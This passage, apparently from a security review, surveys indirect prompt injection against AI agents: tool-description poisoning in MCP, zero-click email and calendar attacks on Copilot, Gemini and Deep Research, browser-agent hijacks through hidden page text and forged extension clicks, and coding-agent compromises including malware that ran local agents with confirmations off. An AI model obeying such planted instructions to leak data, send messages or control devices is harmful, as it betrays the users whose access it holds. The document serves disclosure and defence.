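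Four detectors that examined the tools' descriptions missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious tools. These detectors look for signs of explicit instructions, which the descriptions did not contain. The researchers also tested three versions of an older model, Llama 3, that had been trained to resist prompt injection. When the target was the user's request, the original model chose the malicious tool in 43% of cases, compared with 8%, 10% and 42% for the trained versions. Jia and colleagues attribute the two large reductions mainly to a loss of general skill at using tools. The evidence for this is thin, because the original model chose the correct tool only 18% of the time even without an attack.

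### Changes to the protocol

The first version of MCP did not specify how a server should verify who was using it. The March 2025 version added authorisation based on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account with a limited token instead of their password. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (November 2026) warned that older servers might not have kept up with the revisions.

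Much of this work concerns tokens that reach the wrong service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* says a server must check that each token was meant for it. Otherwise, an attacker could take a token from one service and use it at another. A server should also not pass a user's token unchanged to another service, because this can turn the server into a confused deputy.

The largest revision came out on 28 July 2026. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, published by the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP, lists six changes to authorisation, which is difficult because a single deployment can involve several clients, servers, login services and databases. Under one change, clients must check which login service issued each response. This protects against *mix-up attacks*, in which a client confuses two login services and sends a secret from the honest one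 to the attacker's.

These rules help establish who is connecting to whom and which tokens they may use, but not whether a tool's description is deceptive. The attacker's server in the WhatsApp demonstration could have passed every login check, and the agent would still have sent the messages using the user's valid access to WhatsApp.

The July revision also added a rule that a server's tool list should not vary between connections (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This would make it harder to show a malicious description only to selected users, but an attacker can ignore the rule. Clients can now also store and reuse tool lists. However, the server decides how long a stored list remains valid, according to the Model Context Protocol project. A server can therefore still replace a description when the list expires, unless the client compares the new description with the one the user approved.

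MCP also lets servers label their tools, for instance as read-only or destructive. The project's post on these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026), suggests that a client could skip confirmation for a read-only tool from a trusted server and require it for a destructive one. Several proposals would add labels for tools that read private data, see untrusted content or can send data out, so that a client could recognise when all three are combined, the lethal trifecta. The labels can be unreliable because the server's author writes them. Docs.rs' *ToolAnnotations*, documentation for a programming library, tells developers not to trust the labels unless they trust the server.

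The July revision also made MCP *stateless*, so a server no longer has to remember a session between requests and the client may hold that information instead. The security company Akamai agreed that the revision removed several old risks, but warned that an attacker who could alter the information held by the client might take over a task or reach someone else's data (SC Media, *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers*, 2026). Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the revision moves responsibility for security from the protocol to the developers who use it. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), published in August by the protocol's lead maintainers, makes agent identity and security for businesses a priority for future versions.

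## Summer 2025: cloud assistants that reach mail, phones and homes

By the summer of 2025, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI offered cloud assistants that could read a user's email. Anyone who knew the user's address could send text that the assistant might read, and the assistant acted with the user's access. Between June and September, three groups of researchers published attacks that began with a single message or calendar invitation.

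### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. For each question, it searches the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds whatever seems relevant to the model's context. Outsiders cannot ask Copilot anything, but they can email an employee, and Copilot searched those emails too.

In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, found that an outsider could steal internal data this way. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack. When the employee asked Copilot about a work topic, Copilot's search found the malicious email in the inbox along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot picked out the most sensitive information in its context and leaked it through the web address of an image, as in the attacks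 Rehberger had reported in 2023.

In most earlier attacks, the user had to direct the assistant to a malicious page or document. Ravia calls EchoLeak the first *zero-click* attack on a major AI application, meaning the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The victim still had to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve the email. Aim made retrieval more likely by making the email look relevant to many common questions.

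Microsoft had several safeguards against such attacks, but all of them failed:

- A classifier that looked for prompt injection passed the email, because the instructions read like a request to the employee.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only some ways of writing them.
- The browser could load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses.
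- Copilot normally cited its sources, but the email persuaded it to leave that email out.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the conversation so far and any messages or files it had retrieved. Aim called this an "LLM scope violation", because text from outside the company had caused the model to use the company's internal data. According to Ravia, a company's administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

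Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10 and reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reviews the public record of the attack but does not reproduce it. The paper argues that the attack would have failed if Copilot had never used email from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. It adds that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to exclude outside messages in some situations. Excluding them makes Copilot less useful, since an employee preparing for a negotiation may need both a supplier's emails and the company's own files.

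On 3 December 2026, the same researchers, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks that had used them. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

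### How an invitation reached Gemini's other agents

Copilot could not send email on its own, so EchoLeak had to get data out through Copilot's answers. Google's Gemini assistants could take more actions, such as changing a calendar, opening apps on a phone and controlling devices in the home. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested three of these assistants: the web version, the mobile app and Google Assistant.

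Gemini divides its work among several agents. A central model, the *orchestrator*, handles the user's requests, plans the task and calls specialised agents for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Home and other services. Google had tried to isolate these agents by letting only the orchestrator start another agent and by keeping each agent's context private. However, every agent had to return its results to the orchestrator, and the Calendar agent's results included event titles. Text that an attacker put in an event title could therefore reach the orchestrator, which controlled all the other agents.

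The researchers attacked through the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared document, and needed only the victim's email address. In most tests, the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, and the planted title entered the conversation. Often nothing else happened until the user gave an ordinary reply, such as thanking Gemini. This delay got around Google's safeguard against one agent automatically setting off another. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that Rehberger had demonstrated the technique on Gemini in February 2024.

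Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because it only requires the user to do something most people do several times a day. EchoLeak also needed the user to ask an ordinary question, so the two attacks are more alike than their labels suggest.

A user's settings determine whether an invitation from a stranger appears in their calendar. Google's Andy Wen told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default settings. The researchers replied that some of the attacks had also worked through email subjects and document titles. If Wen is right, fewer people were exposed to invitations from strangers than the study assumes. A stricter setting would still allow invitations from known senders, and the study lists bosses, spouses and former friends among the possible attackers.

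### Fourteen scenarios

Nassi and colleagues sorted 14 scenarios into five classes and rated the risk of each before any new defences.

| Class | Effect of the planted text | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes Gemini's replies in the current conversation | Abusive messages (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Stays in Gemini's memory for later conversations | Disinformation (low) |
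| Tool misuse | Misuses the tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Starts a different Google agent | Opening windows (critical), switching on a boiler (high), switching lights on or off (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming the user's video (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), spreading a worm (critical) |

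In the home scenarios, the Calendar agent read the planted title and the orchestrator then started the Google Home agent. WIRED reports that in a Tel Aviv apartment this turned off the lights, rolled up the shutters over four windows and switched on the boiler. The researchers believe this was the first attack on a generative AI system to have physical effects.

In the phone scenarios, which worked only on Android, the orchestrator started an agent that could open apps and web addresses. One address opened the Zoom app and streamed the user's video to the attacker's meeting. Others opened the browser to reveal the phone's approximate location through its IP address, start a download, or send private data to the attacker's server. Gemini did not need access to the camera, because it could open an app that already had it. An attack could therefore start in a cloud calendar and reach the user's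 phone without exploiting a flaw in Zoom or the browser.

Nassi and colleagues ran these tests only on their own accounts. They also stole little data, just the titles of six meetings in one test and an email's subject line in another. They count 14 demonstrated attacks, but they took the disinformation scenario from Rehberger's earlier work and presented the worm as a possible extension of the email theft.

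### How the researchers scored the risk

The scoring method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for the security of cars. Each threat gets four impact ratings, from negligible to critical, for financial loss, disruption, safety and privacy. The highest is its overall impact. The likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. A fixed table then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.

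The researchers considered the financial loss from the opened windows negligible and the disruption minor, since the user could close them again. They rated the safety impact as severe because a burglar might climb in, and the privacy impact as critical because someone might photograph the resident. The overall impact was therefore critical.

The next table shows the likelihood scores for this threat, first without new defences and then with the ones the researchers proposed.

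| Factor | Without new defences | With the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of AI chips) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an AI expert) |
| Opportunity | 3 (at any time) | 3 (at any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the assistant's defences work) |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
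| User's involvement | 2 (a common request) | 2 (a common request) |
| Average | 2.5, very likely | 1.17, unlikely |

A threat with critical impact and a "very likely" attack is rated a critical risk. Almost all the other threats were also rated "very likely", so their risk ratings differ mainly because of impact. Phishing was rated slightly less likely because the victim also had to enter personal details.

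The study's main result is that 73% of the threats posed a high to critical risk. It rated 10 of the 14 individual scenarios, or 71%, at that level. The 73% figure fits the study's results table, which has 15 rows because it lists the Zoom attack twice.

"Very likely" means that an attack takes little effort. The score does not include how often Gemini followed the planted text, how many users have motorised windows or how many attackers would want to open them. The study makes a strong case that these attacks were easy to prepare, but it does not estimate how often users would suffer one.

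### Google's response and the remaining risk

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and presented them publicly in August. In the meantime, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) described five protections for Gemini:

- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files
- reminders to the model to keep to the user's task
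- removal of suspicious links and a block on outside images
- requests for confirmation before risky actions
- notices that tell users when Gemini has stopped an attack

Google noted that blocking outside images also protected Gemini from the image leak in EchoLeak. Confirmation matters most for home devices, because it can stop a boiler from switching on even if planted text has misled the model. Nassi and colleagues found these protections missing or ineffective in their tests. Google later repeated the attacks with many variations and concluded that its improved defences worked, but it gave no success rates in its statement in the study. Wen told WIRED that malicious hackers had not used the flaws and that real prompt injection attacks were "exceedingly rare".

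The researchers also estimated how much their own proposals would reduce the risk. They suggested keeping the agents' contexts separate, limiting chains of tool calls and using simple rules to check each agent's inputs and outputs. The assistant would also ask for confirmation before acting on outside content. It would compare what Gemini planned to do with and without that content, and consult the user when the plans differed.

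With these defences, the risk of an attacker opening the windows fell from critical to medium. The impact stayed the same, because a successful attack would still open them. Of the 14 threats, six ended up at medium risk, four at low and four at very low. The researchers based these ratings on their judgement of how much harder the attacks would become. They did not build the defences or test Google's own.

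Later attacks suggest that they may have overestimated the effort required, although Google's defences were not identical to their proposals. In January 2026 the security company Miggo reported getting past Gemini's protections with another calendar invitation. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) describes the text planted in the event's description as carefully worded natural language. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Gemini then put summaries of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar event, from which the attacker could obtain them. Google has since addressed the flaw.

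Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that researchers at SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, found another way into Gemini through Android notifications from apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. Nassi and colleagues had warned in 2025 that assistants that automatically process notifications could be attacked without the user asking them to do anything.

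Google no longer expects to fix indirect prompt injection permanently, as Gavish (2026) explains for the company in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. It now collects new attacks, generates variations of them and uses these to retrain its defences. It can change rules on confirmations, links and chains of tool calls more quickly because that does not require retraining a model. Gavish reports that attacks now succeed less often but does not say by how much.

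### ShadowLeak and data that leaves from the cloud

OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. It runs on OpenAI's servers, and users can connect it to Gmail and other accounts.

*ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how an email was used to steal data through this agent. The user asked the agent to research the day's emails, which included a message about a new employee and one from the attacker. The agent read both, then added the employee's name and home address to a web address belonging to the attacker and opened it. The user saw no sign of this and had not approved it.

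OpenAI's safeguards blocked Radware's first attempts. The researchers revised the email until the attack worked every time in repeated tests, though they do not say how many tests they ran. They demonstrated it only with Gmail but expected it to work with any connector that brings in outside text, such as shared files, calendars or chat messages.

ShadowLeak differed from EchoLeak mainly in where the data left. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request for the image, so a stricter browser rule could have stopped it. In ShadowLeak, the emails went from Google's servers to OpenAI's, and the agent sent the stolen details from there to the attacker without passing them through the user's device. A company that inspected all its web traffic and monitored every laptop would see only an employee asking ChatGPT for a report and receiving one.

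OpenAI checked the addresses of images that ChatGPT displayed, but Radware found that no similar check limited the addresses Deep Research could open.

Radware reported the problem on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and acknowledged it on 3 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* dates the public disclosure to 18 September.

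Radware suggests removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, but considers this only a partial defence. Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, prefers to monitor whether the agent's actions match what the user asked for. For Deep Research, such a monitor would need a record of what the agent did on OpenAI's servers. An employer without that record could still decide which accounts its staff may connect to Deep Research.

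### The lethal trifecta

On 16 June 2025, five days after EchoLeak became public, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) described the combination of private data, untrusted content and outward communication. This combination had made the GitHub attack possible, and the data thefts through Copilot, Gemini and Deep Research all depended on it.

| Attack | Private data | Attacker's content | Way out |
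|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Mail, files and chats that Copilot retrieved | An email | An image that the user's browser loaded |
| Data theft through Gemini | Meeting titles and email subjects | Invitations or an email | An address that the phone's browser opened |
| ShadowLeak | A connected Gmail inbox | An email | An address that the agent opened from OpenAI's servers |

Willison listed 14 similar cases from April 2023 to February 2025, involving products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Anthropic and others. Most vendors responded quickly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. That route is often easier to remove than access to private data or to messages from strangers, because an email assistant has to read a mailbox that contains both.

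Leaks are difficult to prevent because an agent may have many ways to send data out. The three ReLeak attacks used different ones, and in Miggo's attack the data left through a calendar event. Blocking web addresses would not have stopped that attack, because writing events is part of what a calendar assistant does.

Willison also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can word the same instructions in endless ways. A vendor can restrict its own product but cannot control what happens when users combine tools from different developers. Willison advises those users to avoid the full combination. Developers later proposed rules that limit which of these powers an agent may have at once.

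The trifecta describes only data theft. To switch on the boiler, the attacker needed only a planted invitation and an agent that could control the device, not private data or a way to send anything out. Cutting off Gemini's access to outside websites would have prevented the thefts through the browser, but the boiler would still have come on unless Gemini asked the user first.

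## 2025 and 2026: agents in the browser and the code editor

The assistants that researchers attacked in the summer of 2025 reached mail, calendars and smart-home devices through connections that Microsoft, Google or OpenAI had set up. A browser agent doesn't need such connections because it reads, clicks and types in the user's own browser, where it can use any site the user is logged in to. A coding agent works in a developer's code editor or command line, where it can usually run commands and read the developer's access keys and files.

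### The rule that separates websites

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a *cookie*, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every later request. The site treats requests with that cookie as the user's own. People can therefore stay logged in to their bank while they visit other sites, some of which may be malicious.

Browsers protect these logins with the *same-origin policy*. An origin is the combination of a page's protocol, domain name and port number, which usually means one website. A script from one origin cannot read data from another unless the other site allows it. A malicious page might still make the browser send a request to the user's bank, an attack called *cross-site request forgery*, but it could not read the reply. Most sites now also check for forged requests.

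The policy restricts scripts, but a user can still read something on one site and type it into another, and so can a browser agent. If instructions on a malicious page cause the agent to open the user's mailbox and copy a message elsewhere, no script has crossed from one origin to another, and the visit looks to the mail service like an ordinary one from a logged-in user. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told Forkast that such browsers "dismantle that security boundary". Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, adds that a built-in assistant may also let attackers command the browser, which can have access to local files and the camera.

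### Brave's tests of Comet

Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has a built-in agent. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* described an attack on Comet. Both worked at Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar agent.

They put instructions in a Reddit comment, behind the tag that hides spoilers until a reader clicks. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account and requested a one-time login code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code, and posted the address and the code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then use them to take over the Perplexity account, though the user had only asked for a summary.

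The malicious text came from Reddit and the stolen data left through it, so blocking unfamiliar websites would not have helped.

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity introduced a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete. A second fix appeared to work on 13 August. Brave published the details a week later. It then tested again, found Comet still vulnerable to this kind of attack, and sent Perplexity another report. Brave's post demonstrates the attack but gives no success rate.

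In October, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described a second way to inject instructions into Comet, which let users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. The researchers wrote instructions in faint blue on a yellow background, which a person would probably miss but Comet could read. A filter that checked only the page's text would not have examined the image. They also tested Fellou, another AI browser, which somewhat resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones. Fellou sent a page's contents to its model as soon as the user asked it to open the page, so the user didn't have to request a summary. Willison (2025) noted that Brave's post left it unclear whether either company had fixed the problem.

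Brave proposed that browsers mark page content as untrusted, check each action against the user's request, and ask before sensitive steps such as sending an email. It also proposed keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing. This applies the principle of least privilege, since an agent that is only summarising a Reddit discussion does not need access to the user's mailbox.

### Attacks that still worked in 2026

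Zenity demonstrated similar attacks a year later at the Black Hat security conference. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists five affected products: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser.

SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes two of the attacks on Atlas. In one, a user asked the agent to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A planted comment diverted the agent to WhatsApp's website, where it sent phishing messages to all the user's contacts. In the other, the agent added items to the user's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Atlas could not press the final purchase button, so it told Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

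Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome began when a user asked for a summary of recent emails. One email contained hidden instructions that led the agent to run the attacker's code. The code copied the contents of the inbox and could share every file in the user's Google Drive with the attacker. Zenity also took over Slack and X accounts by having the agent read login codes from the user's mail, much as Brave had done with Comet.

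According to SecurityWeek, neither company had patched the flaws when Zenity published its findings in August 2026. OpenAI had acknowledged the report it received in January. Anthropic had classed the reports it received as "informative", a label companies generally give to reports they don't plan to treat as security flaws. According to SecurityWeek, Atlas has no easy patch because the attack depends on an agentic browser's intended ability to read web pages and act on other sites where the user is logged in.

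### The forged click in Claude for Chrome

A browser agent shares the browser with *extensions*, add-on programs such as ad blockers, many of which have permission to alter web pages. Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, is itself an extension and accepts certain commands from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found that Claude in Chrome trusted any script running on that site, including scripts inserted by other extensions. A malicious extension with no special permissions could therefore give Claude any instructions. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed.

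In May Anthropic limited these outside commands to nine fixed tasks. Three were practice tasks for new users and three involved particular websites, such as the delivery service DoorDash. The other three read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

Manifold Security, another security company, found that a malicious extension could still start these tasks. The Hacker News (2026) explains that a task began when the user clicked a button on claude.ai, but Claude for Chrome never checked whether the click came from a person, so another extension could create the button and simulate the click. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports that the May fix changed which tasks could be requested but did not restrict who could request them.

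By default, Claude asked for approval before acting, so the user had a chance to refuse a task they had not started. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with approvals off. The attacker had less control than with ClaudeBleed, because they could choose a task but not write its instructions. The attack also required the victim to have installed a malicious extension with access to claude.ai.

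Manifold reported a second flaw, which made Claude's side panel skip all permission checks if its web address contained a certain setting. Only Claude for Chrome could create such an address, so an attacker would first have needed to find another flaw. With that additional flaw, the attacker could have used the forged click to read a user's mail silently, even in the default mode.

Anthropic received both reports on 21 May, acknowledged them the next day and later closed them. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click and "remains open pending a complete fix". It did not accept that the second report described a flaw, arguing that the setting applied only to tasks the user had already told Claude to run unattended. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic's internal report on the fix was marked resolved before 9 June, yet Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in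 the version released on 7 July. The Hacker News also examined that version and confirmed both problems. There was no patch as of 14 July.

In August Anthropic fully released the extension to all paying users. By default, the extension now approves actions it judges safe, after a classifier checks that they match the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports tests using attacks by professional testers. Without extra safeguards, the attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With all the safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5.

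These results concern instructions hidden in web content, and the announcement does not mention the forged click. Better resistance to prompt injection would not necessarily stop a forged click, which starts one of Anthropic's own tasks. A classifier that compares actions with the user's request may treat that task as the request. Manifold's attack worked the same way whichever Claude model the user had chosen.

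### From an extension to the whole computer

Other companies' products had the same problem. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reports that researchers at Forever Security used one extension to reach the AI features of five products. Each product accepted commands from a trusted web page, such as Gemini's page for Chrome, and the extension inserted its own code into that page. In Chrome, this gave the extension access to local files, the camera and the microphone. In Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could control the agent.

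Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed a less serious one in Edge in July. The findings on the other three products come from Forever Security's account. All the attacks were demonstrations, and each required the victim to have the malicious extension installed.

In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape*, also from Forever Security, showed that an extension could get beyond the browser. Claude Dispatch let users send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an app whose agent can run commands on the computer. Any extension that could control claude.ai could also use Dispatch. In the test, Claude did not immediately install an unfamiliar software package. The researchers sent reassuring messages that appeared to come from the user and had a script click the approval buttons. Claude then installed the package, which opened the calculator app.

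An extension on one computer could cause the command to run on another. For example, if an employee used a personal Claude account on a work laptop, an extension on their home computer could reach the laptop, even if the employer controlled every extension on its own machines.

Anthropic received the report in May, accepted it, and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Weizman argues that retiring Dispatch does not fix the underlying problem, because other Claude features also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. In Weizman's view, a logged-in web session does not prove that the user authorised a command.

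### How text in a repository reaches a coding agent

A *repository* holds a software project's code and its history. In the 2025 attack through GitHub's MCP server, the planted instructions were in an issue on a public repository. Instructions can also be planted in the code, its documentation or a *pull request*, which is a proposed change with a title, a description and comments. An agent that fixes an issue or reviews a pull request reads this text and acts with the developer's permissions, which may cover much more than that project.

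In July 2026 Manifold Security demonstrated a similar attack on Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for hosting code and managing software projects. *Invisible Ink* (2026) explains that the instructions were in a pull request's description, inside a comment that the browser did not display. The reviewer saw a small, ordinary change, but the reviewer's agent also received the hidden text. The agent then leaked data from unrelated projects. Underhill (2026) explains in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the agent reached this data with the reviewer's own permissions, so the attacker didn't need access to those projects as long as the reviewer had it.

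Microsoft already had a protection called *spotlighting*, which marks outside text so the model can recognise it as data, but *Invisible Ink* reports a gap in that protection. A token limited to the project under review would have prevented the agent from reaching the other projects, even if it had followed the instructions.

Some teams also run coding agents automatically whenever someone opens an issue or pull request. These agents run on build servers that often hold the keys for testing and publishing software, and there may be nobody to approve what they do. VPNCentral's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* describes an attack by the researcher Aonan Guan that affected agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Text in pull request titles, issues or comments made the agents reveal keys. The agents could post the keys in a comment or code change on GitHub,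 so the attacker did not need a server to receive them.

### IDEsaster

The code editor itself can make a misled agent more dangerous. In December 2025 the researcher Ari Marzouk published more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and their extensions, found over six months, under the name IDEsaster. An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with built-in tools for running and testing programs. The Hacker News (2025) lists Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline among the affected products.

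Marzouk's attacks generally had three stages. First, planted text misled the agent. The agent then took an action that didn't need the user's approval, such as changing a project file. Finally, an ordinary editor feature reacted to the changed file, for instance by running a program or contacting a web address. These features were older than the agents, and editor makers had considered them safe because they expected only the developer to change the relevant files.

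Marzouk was most surprised that several of the attacks worked on every AI editor tested. This was partly because many of these products build on the same few editors and inherit their features. A company that examined only its own agent could therefore miss the flaw. Twenty-four of the flaws received numbers in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of security flaws, but a number does not mean that users have installed a fix. IDEsaster was a research project, so its results are little evidence of how often criminals use such attacks.

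### The tampering with Amazon Q

Attackers reached real developers in two incidents in the summer of 2025. The first involved Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, whose extension for the editor Visual Studio Code had more than 900,000 installs. In July an outsider added a prompt to the extension's public source code, and Amazon included the prompt in an official release. The prompt contained instructions for the agent to delete the user's files and the resources in their Amazon cloud account.

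Amazon traced the intrusion to an access token in its build system that had more permissions than it needed. The attacker's instructions arrived inside software that users already trusted, so the attacker did not have to mislead an agent with a document or web page. Even developers who avoided suspicious repositories would have received the instructions with a routine update.

Amazon said that a coding error had stopped the prompt from running and that no customers had lost anything. It revoked the token, withdrew the release and issued a clean version. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that they had made the prompt harmless on purpose, as a warning about Amazon's security. By both accounts the deletion did not happen, but Amazon's release checks had missed the change, so a working version might have reached users in the same way.

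### Nx and the AI tools already on the machine

In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software. They exploited a flaw in the project's automated GitHub workflow to steal the token for publishing new versions, then released malicious versions that stayed available for about five hours.

The malicious versions ran a script when a developer installed them. The script collected passwords, access tokens and other secrets, as such malware often does, and also looked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it started the agent with confirmations turned off and instructed it to search the computer for files likely to contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The script then published what it had gathered in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

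Security companies described this as the first known malware to use victims' own AI tools in this way. The script gave the agents their instructions directly, as a user would, so this was not indirect prompt injection, and training a model to distrust web pages and documents would not have prevented it. Some of the agents refused the request, but the malware could still steal many credentials without their help. The agents mainly saved the attackers from writing a search program for every kind of secret.

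The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 stolen secrets in the repositories it examined, and attackers later used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitHub disabled the repositories that held the stolen data, and the Nx team removed the malicious versions and tightened its publishing rules. These measures could not recover data that others had already copied, so developers had to replace every exposed key.

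Attackers have also exploited the popularity of coding agents to spread malware. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) analyses an extension for the Cursor editor that used the Claude Code name and gave its makers lasting remote access to the victim's computer.

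## From late 2025: what defences can and cannot guarantee

Until late 2025, most defences against indirect prompt injection aimed to stop attacks from succeeding. Developers trained models to ignore planted instructions, marked outside text as untrusted and scanned it for attacks. By the end of that year, leading AI companies and a government security agency accepted that some attacks would probably always get through. Designers increasingly asked how much harm an agent could do after an attack succeeded.

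### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) retested 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences targeted prompt injection and others *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get a model to break its maker's rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When attackers adapted to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

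Developers had usually tested their defences on a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose attack program given little computing time. Nasr and colleagues let attackers see the result of each attempt and revise their attacks. Some attackers were automated, and more than 500 people took part in an online competition. The table gives results for defences against prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | How it should work | Success of adaptive attacks |
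|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks which text to trust, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95%, compared with as little as 1% for fixed attacks |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% against a defence that had reported 2% |
| Filters | A separate classifier looks for attacks | Above 90% against three filters, 71% against a fourth |
| Hidden checks | Tests whether outside text changes the model's behaviour | 76% against one defence, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked |

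On a selected set of scenarios, the human attackers together succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases.

The tests favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power. Those attacking the filters could also see the classifier's confidence score, which an outsider normally couldn't. A criminal who could send only one email would probably do much worse. The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still considered filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences depended on a model or classifier reacting correctly to hostile text, and none put fixed limits on what the agent could do.

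### Two official statements

Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised developers to stop looking for a complete fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls comparing the two attacks dangerous because it suggests that they have a similar cure. Language models inherently lack a distinction between commands and data, and training and marking only add one on top. David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which developers can fix.

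The NCSC therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with ordinary software outside the model. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more access than the stranger. Developers should also log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for it.

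OpenAI agreed about the problem but had more confidence in improving the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) compared prompt injection to online scams and described it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company planned to find attacks before criminals did and make them steadily more expensive to carry out. Outside experts quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) called the risks "a feature not a bug".

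### Training and classifiers

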